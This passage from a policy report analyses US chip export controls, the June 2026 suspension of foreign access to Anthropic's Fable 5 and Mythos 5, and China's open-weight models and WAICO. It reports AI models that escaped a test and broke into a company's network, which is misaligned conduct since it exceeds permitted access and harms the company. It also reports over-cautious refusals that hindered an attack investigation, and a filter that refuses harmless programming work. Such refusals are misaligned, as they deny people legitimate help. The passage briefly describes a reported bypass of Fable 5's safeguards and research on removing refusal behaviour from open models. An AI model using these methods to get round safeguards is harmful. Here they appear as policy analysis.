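| Poland, Kenya | Country quota | No licence based on destination |
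| Brazil, Malaysia | Country quota | Licence, with an exception for qualifying American companies |
| UAE, Kazakhstan | Country quota | Licence |
| China | Licence, normally refused | Licence |

For most developing countries, the 2026 rules are more generous than the quotas would have been. But their exception for American companies awkwardly favours renting compute from foreigners over owning it. An American cloud provider can bring chips into Brazil without a licence, while a Brazilian company or university that wants its own has to apply for one. One argument for the exception is security, since the US government can punish an American company more easily if its chips go missing.

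The remote-access control also applies after a sale. If the owner of a Malaysian data centre later decides to rent much of it to a Chinese customer, the owner may need an American licence to do so, even though the machines are already in Malaysia and paid for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as treating remote access like physical shipments. This is a reasonable way to enforce the controls on China, but it subjects the Malaysian owner to American law in a transaction that may involve no American company.

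### Did chip controls slow China?

Chip smuggling is the clearest sign that the controls have had an effect. Buyers would hardly pay smugglers for hardware they could order legally, so Chinese companies evidently want more American chips than the rules allow. Controls on chipmaking equipment are also a plausible reason why Huawei cannot meet that demand. China would almost certainly have bought more chips without the controls, though nobody can observe how many more.

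The controls' effect on the quality of Chinese models is less clear. The United States has added about seven times as much compute as China since 2022. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a sevenfold disadvantage corresponds to a delay of nearly two years. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and widely available ones, many of them Chinese, at a few months at most. Chinese developers can compensate by concentrating their chips on a few training runs, using published methods and renting compute abroad, which isn't counted in figures on chips inside China. The controls have probably done less to limit the quality of China's best models than to limit how many people its developers can serve and the experiments they can run.

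Smuggling weakens the controls considerably. By Epoch AI's median estimate, it has supplied about a third of China's compute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee with regret on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), though he did not confirm the scale. His admission is credible because it was against Nvidia's interest. He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law.

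In the written testimony, Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer at the centre of the inquiry, was diverting chips to China, and promised to investigate further. Nvidia has created a senior compliance post and software to help detect smuggling. Huang argued that no company can stop smuggling alone, which may be true, but a seller that profits from each order has little incentive to look for reasons to refuse one.

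Country quotas might have helped a little. A smuggler could not have moved hundreds of thousands of chips through a country allowed only 50,000, unless the chips came from approved operators or through small orders. But smugglers could have spread their purchases across several countries, and 150 quotas of 50,000 add up to 7.5 million chips, more than eleven times Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled. Checking who receives the chips, and whether the chips are still there a year later, addresses the problem more directly and burdens honest buyers less.

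### The cost to other countries

Delayed and abandoned projects leave few records, so the harm to third countries is hard to measure. Kazakhstan's long wait for its first supercomputer is one documented delay. Unpredictability is probably a greater harm. *America's AI chip rules keep changing*, in Tom's Hardware, argues that Washington's indecision is hurting the rest of the world.

A Brazilian company planning a data centre at the end of 2024, for example, needed no American licence for its chips. In January 2025 the US announced that a national quota would apply from May, then said in May that it would not. In November 2026 the company faced a licence requirement after all. Lenders and electricity suppliers have to commit money years before a data centre opens, and they will charge more, or stay away, if a foreign government may change the rules during construction. Unlike a large American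 provider, a Brazilian university cannot move its investment to another country.

### Capacity or dependence

American officials present the export packages as a way for other countries to build AI capacity. A government that buys one may get a working data centre, models and applications years sooner than it could assemble them itself. Kerry argues that no country, including the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone, so countries should manage their dependence and seek control where it is useful and feasible. By this standard, a foreign package can be a reasonable purchase. A country also learns from running the equipment if its own engineers operate it.

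The seller's priorities still limit what the buyer gets. Huang testified that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, so a buyer who accepts this principle agrees to stay behind the United States. Selling all the layers together can also make each one harder to replace later, especially if local developers build their applications around a single company's models and tools.

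One can judge how much capacity a package has built by what would keep working if the supplier's government turned hostile. A country with its own chips, downloaded models and trained staff could keep running much of what it had, though it might not get new chips or spare parts, while a country that had mainly received subscriptions would be left with very little.

A buyer can use the contract to protect itself, for instance by requiring that its own staff run the data centre, that the hardware accept other suppliers' models, and that the seller give notice before ending a service. But the seller cannot promise that its government will honour these terms. Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, and regards distrust of the United States as a leading reason. Kerry also thinks the US government damaged its own export programme in June 2026, when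 it ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of its newest models.

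## The June 2026 US order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models

Anthropic was already limiting access to its strongest models before the US government intervened. In April 2026 it withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic offered the model first to organisations that would use it to repair software. Canada's AI minister called withholding the model "responsible", according to Global News' *Canada's AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is 'responsible'* (2026). Two months later, when the US government was deciding who could use Mythos's successors, Canada's prime minister described a restriction on them as a warning about dependence.

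### Project Glasswing and its waiting list

Anthropic called its staged-access programme Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. It expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted to give defenders a head start, much like Toner's adaptation buffer.

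The programme had about 200 partners by 2 June 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports roughly 50 partners in April and about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries, on 2 June. Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) instead says that the June expansion alone reached more than 200 companies and governments. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model, so the number with working access in early June was probably lower.

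The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* named Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India among those countries, and Samsung, the payments network Swift and NATO among the recipients. India was the only developing country the newspaper named. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such partners is a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, but it favours large software suppliers. An attack on the tax office of Costa Rica, a country of about five million, could never affect nearly that many people, though the office would benefit when a supplier repaired software it used.

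Many others asked to join. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Kapoor and Zutshi write that India had requested Mythos to study the risks to its banks and telecommunications. Kerry heard foreign diplomats complain that Anthropic had at first admitted only American participants. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate terms for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

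Access alone would not have protected these applicants. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic reported that checking and fixing them had become the bottleneck.

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

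Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted partners. American and British government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the US government had also approved the release.

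At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

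The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains why nationality is a poor basis for controlling a cloud service. Customers register with an email address and can disguise their location with common software. Even with a perfect passport check, an American could have passed the model's answers to a foreigner.

The two sides disagree about how the dispute reached this point. A White House official described export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

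On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again. The permission included foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

| Period in 2026 | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | Vetted partners |
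| 12–26 June | None | None |
| 26–30 June | None | More than 100 US institutions |
| From 1 July | General public worldwide | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners added later |

The more dangerous version came back first because the government knew who would be using it. Lifting the order gave foreign partners little immediate benefit. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it no longer needed a licence to restore their access to Mythos 5 but was still coordinating with the government about doing so.

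### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. He cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Lutnick also cited a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials feared that those services would use the models. They had also worried that Anthropic was giving Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

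Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave this fear some basis. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

Lawyers also doubt that a foreigner who asks a model a question has received an export. Customers never receive the weights or the source code. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under those rules. Even the January 2025 chip rule did not restrict hosted models.

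The government's best answer is probably that access allows distillation, in which someone asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers, slowly copying the first model's abilities. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that people can also reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program does not count as an export under the same rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

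The decision also bypassed the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments give ordinary licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk.

Anthropic disputed that the risk was new. It reported that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results that had alarmed officials. If so, Fable 5 added almost no danger in this case. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar argument in an open letter. Outsiders could not weigh the government's evidence because officials did not disclose it. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to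 block unsafe releases if it acts under a clear and transparent law.

### The terms of the lifting and the delay of GPT-5.6

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for its current and future models. He reserved the right to restore them, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and added a filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. None of these terms gave foreign governments advance notice of another suspension or a chance to contest one.

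Two White House offices asked OpenAI to accept a milder restriction on its next model, GPT-5.6, by limiting the launch to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied on 26 June, but its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* objected that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners", among others. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, after what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "many changes", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

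According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. But it agreed two weeks after the government forced a competitor to shut down its best products. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily. A foreign customer waiting for GPT-5.6 was in much the same position as one waiting for Fable 5, but had no published order to challenge.

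### What foreign governments lost and how they reacted

Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Commission also had to take its case to Washington. The article lists NATO and ENISA among the organisations that lost access without warning, but this seems overstated for ENISA, which other reports describe as still negotiating when the order came. ENISA probably lost an offer it had not yet been able to use. The controls named only the two new models, so foreign partners who already had Mythos Preview may have kept it.

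The political response was much larger than these immediate losses. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). French president Emmanuel Macron called the order a "wake-up call" and the reaction behind it "strictly nationalist", according to the Grenada Chronicle.

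AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists politicians who otherwise agree on little among those calling for AI sovereignty, including the French rivals Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella and the Dutch politician Geert Wilders. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, used the American safety measure to criticise Britain for putting safety regulation ahead of building AI.

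Many European politicians complained that Washington held a "kill switch", and Barbados has since demanded an off switch of its own. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* objects that Anthropic lost only its two best models and continued to serve Europe with the others. That describes the damage fairly but does not answer the complaint about Washington's power. The government removed the two models with only a letter, and nothing in its legal reasoning would obviously have stopped it from naming others.

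In India, people drew different lessons. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, reacted strongly, and industry leaders called for more investment in Indian models. The technology entrepreneur Nandan Nilekani preferred to focus on applications, according to Outlook Business' *US blocks foreign access to advanced AI models*. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports that others proposed a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, about $5 billion, or greater use of open-source and Chinese models. On 25 June, thirteen days after the United States abruptly cut off India's access to the two models, the Indian government announced American assurances that this kind of abrupt denial of access to AI would not happen, according to headlines collected in the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI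 Technologies* (2026).

More speeches than policies followed the order, and some of the policies that commentators linked to it came earlier. The European Commission published its technology sovereignty package on 3 June. The package aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, but *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the Commission had not confirmed how to pay for the estimated €422 billion of investment. Canada released its national AI strategy the week before the order.

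The clearest examples of a direct response come from India. The government asked its policy institute, Niti Aayog, to find gaps in the country's AI strategy, according to the Free Press Journal's *Govt to double down on indigenous AI infra development*. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the IT ministry began building its own capability to test critical software instead of waiting for Mythos.

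The link to the June order is weaker in Europe. The Dutch government's *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026) appeared on 3 July and supports stronger European AI capacity, but ministers had probably settled most of it before June. A European Commission action plan in July aims to improve model testing and arrange secure access to advanced systems, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The Commission is also preparing a secure testing platform for the end of 2026. These measures would better prepare Europe to use American models, a more modest aim than replacing them.

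### Who outside the United States has these models now

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 have been on general sale since July. Anthropic still restricts the Mythos line, and ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after a three-month delay. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor the British government's testing institute had received, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The order was in force for only 18 days of the delay. The long argument over the nature and scope of ENISA's access caused part of the rest.

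In October Anthropic opened an expanded verification programme with three levels of access. Security teams can apply to join, and Anthropic has moved the Glasswing partners into it. The newest version, Mythos 5.2, is available only to organisations that pass such vetting. Its price starts at $8 per million units of input text, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview. For a small country's cybersecurity team, getting approved may now be a bigger obstacle than the price.

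A country can also benefit from Claude Mythos 5 without having access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. Their repairs reach everyone who installs the updates, including people in countries that never get access.

### Did the order show that restriction can work quickly?

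The order succeeded if judged by speed. Within hours, it stopped the use of a model that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for this approach, which is that an official who suspects that foreigners can unlock a dangerous ability should stop access first and settle the technical argument later, because nobody can take back what an attacker has already learned.

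That reasoning is strongest when the danger is severe and nothing but the suspension would stop an attacker. If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could have turned to several other models, at least one of them Chinese. No public evidence shows that the suspension prevented an attack. It did take the newest models away from defenders, a harm the security experts stressed in their letter. The order may have hastened the new filter, though Anthropic could have added one without an 18-day shutdown.

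The speed also depended on Anthropic obeying the order and hosting the models itself, since Lutnick could not have recalled open weights. The government had another quick option besides a worldwide ban on foreigners. The list of approved institutions on 26 June shows that it could restrict a model by vetting users, and it could have put allied agencies on that list.

### Did it drive allies to build or buy elsewhere?

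Five US senators warned in August that foreign customers might hedge by adopting Chinese models, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). They reported that the share price of a Chinese AI lab under US trade restrictions had roughly doubled after the suspension of foreign access. If the suspension caused the rise, investors expected the lab to gain from it, but the rise does not show that any government had switched to Chinese models.

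The senators did give one example of a company using a Chinese model instead of an American one. OpenAI models had escaped a test and broken into the company's network, and American models' refusals hindered its investigation of the attack. The company switched because of over-cautious safeguards, not nationality. The broader filter that helped end the June dispute could make such cases more common.

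Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance in 2013, expects lasting damage to trust. After the leaks, Europeans looked for local suppliers, and German chancellor Angela Merkel called for a "European internet". European courts later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Yet according to figures Nolan cites, over 80% of the technology the EU uses and 70% of its cloud computing still come from outside the bloc. Anger at Washington changed European law more than what Europeans bought. The response to the June order has been similar so far, since Brussels spent the summer seeking more access to Mythos.

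A rough calculation suggests why a government might stay with an American supplier. If a national model could do 60% as much useful work as the best American one, a government with no backup would still get more work from the American model unless it lost access for more than 146 days a year. The June cut-off lasted 18 days, and customers could still use an older Anthropic model.

The calculation gives every day equal weight, but in cyber defence, losing a model during an attack could matter more than months of normal service. It also leaves out the influence Washington gains if another government has to worry about the next letter. Both are good reasons to keep a tested substitute ready, such as a second supplier or an open-weight model on local machines, but much weaker reasons to train a national frontier model, which would cost far more and might still be less capable than the models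 Anthropic left running.

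## China's open-weight models and its World AI Cooperation Organization

A government that wants a backup for an American model can download an open-weight model, and the most capable of these come from Chinese companies. China's leaders present these models as help for developing countries. In July 2026 they founded an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to spread AI. People in many countries already use the models, but China was still setting up WAICO in November.

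### What a country gets with the weights

Suppose a health ministry runs Kimi K3 in its own data centre. Patient records stay in the building, and doctors can use the model even when the country's internet connection fails. No foreign company or government can switch it off. The ministry can also train the model further on local medical text, for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

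Adapting a model to a neglected language is harder. Models process text in fragments called tokens. A model built mainly for English and Chinese tends to split words in a language like Chichewa into many small tokens, so each answer takes more computing. Further training can improve the answers, but only if someone has collected enough text in that language.

The ministry also needs chips. Kimi K3 would fit on 18 H100s instead of 35 if engineers compressed each weight to half a byte, but this usually reduces quality somewhat. According to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026), the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, has said that researchers and developers across Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 AI chips. Even if all of these chips matched the H100 and were in one place, they could hold at most 28 copies of the uncompressed model. Smaller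 models are much easier to run. One with 32 billion weights, compressed in the same way, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

The model's maker cannot cut the ministry off, but if the ministry rents chips from an American cloud company, that company still can. The ministry also has no right to the next version of the model. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but in 2025 it withheld those of its largest, Qwen3-Max. An old copy keeps working, though its knowledge of medicine or software flaws goes out of date.

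The ministry also had no say in how Moonshot trained the model. In 2025 the US government's AI testing centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The testers work for a rival government, but anyone with the weights can repeat their tests. Users can sometimes correct such a bias, as the American company Perplexity did in 2025 when it retrained a DeepSeek model to answer questions that Chinese censors block. But developers can only correct a bias that somebody has noticed, and nobody can yet rule out hidden behaviour by inspecting a large model's weights.

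### How widely people use Chinese models

Nobody can count the private copies of an open-weight model, because its developer cannot track them after download, so the available figures measure other things.

Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. It put DeepSeek's market share at 49% in Cuba, one of the few Latin American countries where the company had a large share. But these estimates include DeepSeek's free chatbot, which runs on the company's own servers. A student in Addis Ababa who uses the chatbot sends questions abroad and can lose the service overnight, so this use gives Ethiopia no more control than ChatGPT does.

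AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, built a 2025 version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen. Feng and Zhang (2026), in *WAIC highlights China's practical AI solutions, growing role in Global South cooperation*, quote a UN official and an Uzbek technology practitioner who say Chinese open models give developing countries more "accessible, affordable and applicable" options. The article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper and includes no measurements, but the point about cost is plausible. Developers also have non-Chinese options. A Chilean-led group built Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, on Llama, from the American company Meta.

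The best-known worldwide figure comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025), which studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' models accounted for about 17% of downloads and American ones for just under 16%. However, one engineer's software may download the same model hundreds of times, and people may not use the models they download.

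### Three months behind, or seven

Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that, as of 3 December, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

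The estimates are compatible because Raschka compared overall benchmark scores, while Epoch AI looked at one difficult skill. Kimi K3 also fell well short of the leading American models in the simulated attack in July, which suggested a wider gap in hacking. Both estimates may understate the distance to the true frontier, because the leading laboratories have stronger models they have not released.

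For a country that relies on open weights, the gap is one of the tradeoffs of independence. If a ministry takes six months to test, install and adapt a new model, a three-month gap becomes a nine-month one. That delay would make little difference to a tax office, but it might matter to a team defending a power grid.

The gap also limits what restrictions on closed models can achieve, because anyone a government shuts out of a new closed model can expect a comparable open one after roughly that long. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026. With Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months, an open model with similar hacking skills would arrive around October or November, near the start of the range Anthropic forecast.

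A restriction of this kind therefore helps most when defenders use the time it gives them. If a hospital needs five months to repair its systems, a seven-month gap between the closed model and an equally capable open one lets it finish with two months to spare, while a three-month gap leaves it exposed for two. Once the open model is available, keeping the closed one restricted mainly inconveniences people who obey the rules.

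The gap between closed and open-weight models can change. Limiting access to closed models could slow open developers, who may learn from those models through distillation. Chip controls could also slow them. But if only the closed developers stopped improving their models, a three-month lead would disappear in about three months. A restriction meant to last longer would have to cover open-weight developers too, many of them in China.

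### Whether to limit the release of powerful weights

The main argument for limiting the release of model weights is that a release cannot be undone. If a published model turns out to help people build weapons, its maker can only issue a warning and a safer version, and attackers will ignore both.

Built-in safeguards offer little protection in the meantime, because anyone with a model's weights and modest skill can suppress most of its refusals. Arditi and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this on 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared each model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found a single pattern associated with refusing. When they suppressed that pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests and kept nearly all their other abilities.

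Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start may work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of several small models. This did little harm to the models' other abilities, and they resisted extensive efforts to teach them the missing material. They could still use such information if a user pasted it into a request. The method also suits biology better than hacking, since a model needs to understand software flaws to repair them.

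Opponents of limits point out that open weights make such research possible. Outsiders could not have run Arditi and colleagues' experiment on a closed model without its maker's help. Open weights also increase competition, because any cloud company can host the same model and undercut the others, and the maker cannot raise the price of copies people already have. Poorer countries often have no alternative, because few could afford to train a comparable model and a foreign government can block access to a hosted one.

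A limit in one country would also do little if developers elsewhere kept publishing model weights. If American companies had stopped releasing theirs in 2025, Kimi K3 would still have appeared, and buyers in Nairobi would have had fewer alternatives to Chinese models.

The two sides of this dispute often have different models in mind. There is a strong case for openness with the great majority of models, including those that translate, read scans or write ordinary software, and for limits on any model that would give a novice a serious new ability to cause mass harm before defences are ready. For such a model, delaying the release of its weights while defenders get hosted access seems easier to justify than a permanent ban, since other developers will probably match it anyway. Developers would have to test for the ability before release, and the delay would achieve little without Chinese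 companies' cooperation.

### American, European and Chinese policy

The US government currently encourages open weights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports American open models, partly because the government expects them to become standards abroad. US export controls on weights never covered open models, and those on closed models ended in November 2026. US export rules also generally do not apply to published technology, so officials worried about a particular model would have to act before its maker releases it.

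The European Union regulates the makers of open models without banning release. Its AI Act excuses them from some paperwork unless a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training compute. The maker of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict the model's sale in the EU and fine its maker, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

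China promotes open models as part of its foreign policy. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* says China is using them, along with partnerships abroad, to challenge the American lead in chips, cloud computing and AI companies. China's rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, so they do little to control how people abroad use downloaded models. They also don't require Moonshot or Alibaba to publish their next model. A country that builds its public services on Chinese weights therefore relies on those companies continuing to give them away.

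### The agreement signed in Shanghai

Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that ten of them were African and twelve Asian, and that the rest included Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus, Serbia and Russia. These add up to 28, so the list presumably leaves out China.

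Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. In November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the organization had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua, the state news agency.

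Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, gives the most detailed account of the text. The members' stated purposes are to make AI available to all, build a fair and non-discriminatory environment for its development, narrow the gap in access, and deal with its risks together. They plan to set up a platform that matches countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to cooperate on training, technical standards and open-source software. The organisation covers only civilian AI, so it has no role in disputes over autonomous weapons.

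Any state can apply to join the organization. Each member has one vote on the governing Council, as Sytnik (2026) notes in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Members first seek consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all of them voted, 18 could pass a decision. China could therefore be outvoted, at least under the formal rules.

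The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that with three members, two could hold a meeting and one could carry a decision. The second claim is slightly wrong, because a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, so both members would have to agree unless one abstained. The broader concern is reasonable, since a few early members could set the rules of procedure before most signatories had joined.

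Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency with ten classes of contribution and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the gift does not distort the organisation's aims. Depending on how strictly the Council applies that condition, a company that sells AI could help pay for a body that coordinates technical standards for its customers.

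None of these provisions guarantees a poor country a specific amount of help. WAICO gives developing countries many votes but, unlike the Montreal Protocol's fund, no defined claim on money, or on Chinese chips and models.

### What the organisation offers on sovereignty and safety

China's foreign ministry describes WAICO as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. In a position paper it took to a UN meeting on digital security in July, China said that countries should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and may "independently choose their paths" in developing technology, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

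This principle appeals to governments that resent foreign licensing offices and conditional aid. It can also shield a government that uses AI to monitor its critics, because it protects a state's choices whether or not citizens had any part in them.

Members commit to promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI and to sharing good practice. Magliveras describes no inspections, compute limits or tests that a model must pass. He suggests that members could later adopt binding rules, which might influence negotiations at the UN. For now, a country can join without restricting its companies, which makes membership attractive but means the organization adds little protection against a dangerous model.

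### China's account and its critics

Chinese president Xi Jinping called WAICO a response to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He has also warned of a "new historical injustice" in AI, a phrase that analysts interviewed for CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI* (2026) trace to a long-standing Chinese narrative about the harm of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. The argument resembles Chang's complaint about the ladder, with export controls in place of trade rules. It is persuasive coming from a country under such controls, although China has an obvious interest in weakening them.

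Some foreign leaders endorsed the organization. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, called the organization a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, which had waited a long time for American chips, thought the organization could become a leading institution.

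Critics expect China to gain influence over WAICO's members. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of comments published by the Central European research institute CEIAS, Veronika Blablová warns that Serbia's membership lends European legitimacy to an alternative to rights-based governance. She nevertheless considers China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far. Doubts come even from Russia, which is friendly to China. Sytnik, who advises on Russia's role in the BRICS group of emerging economies, asks whether WAICO will turn developing countries' numerical majority into technological strength or merely enlarge China's sphere of influence.

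The mechanism would probably be commercial. If members adopt technical standards that Chinese products already meet, and find suppliers through a platform based in Shanghai, Chinese companies will have an advantage even if no one imposes conditions. The result could be much like the American export packages. A buyer can protect itself by choosing downloadable models that run on several makers' chips and avoiding services available from only one Chinese cloud provider.

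Washington has objected more directly. In August it was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese camp, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Such a demand would weaken the American promise of "strategic autonomy". The WAICO membership terms that Magliveras describes do not prevent members from working with the United States, so a country that wants the benefits of both camps would have reason to resist.

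### What members have received

Four months after its launch, the organisation had delivered very little. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first to ratify, so the agreement needed at least two more ratifications to take effect. Three days later, the foreign ministry said it would keep working to make the organisation operational and focus on practical cooperation with developing countries.

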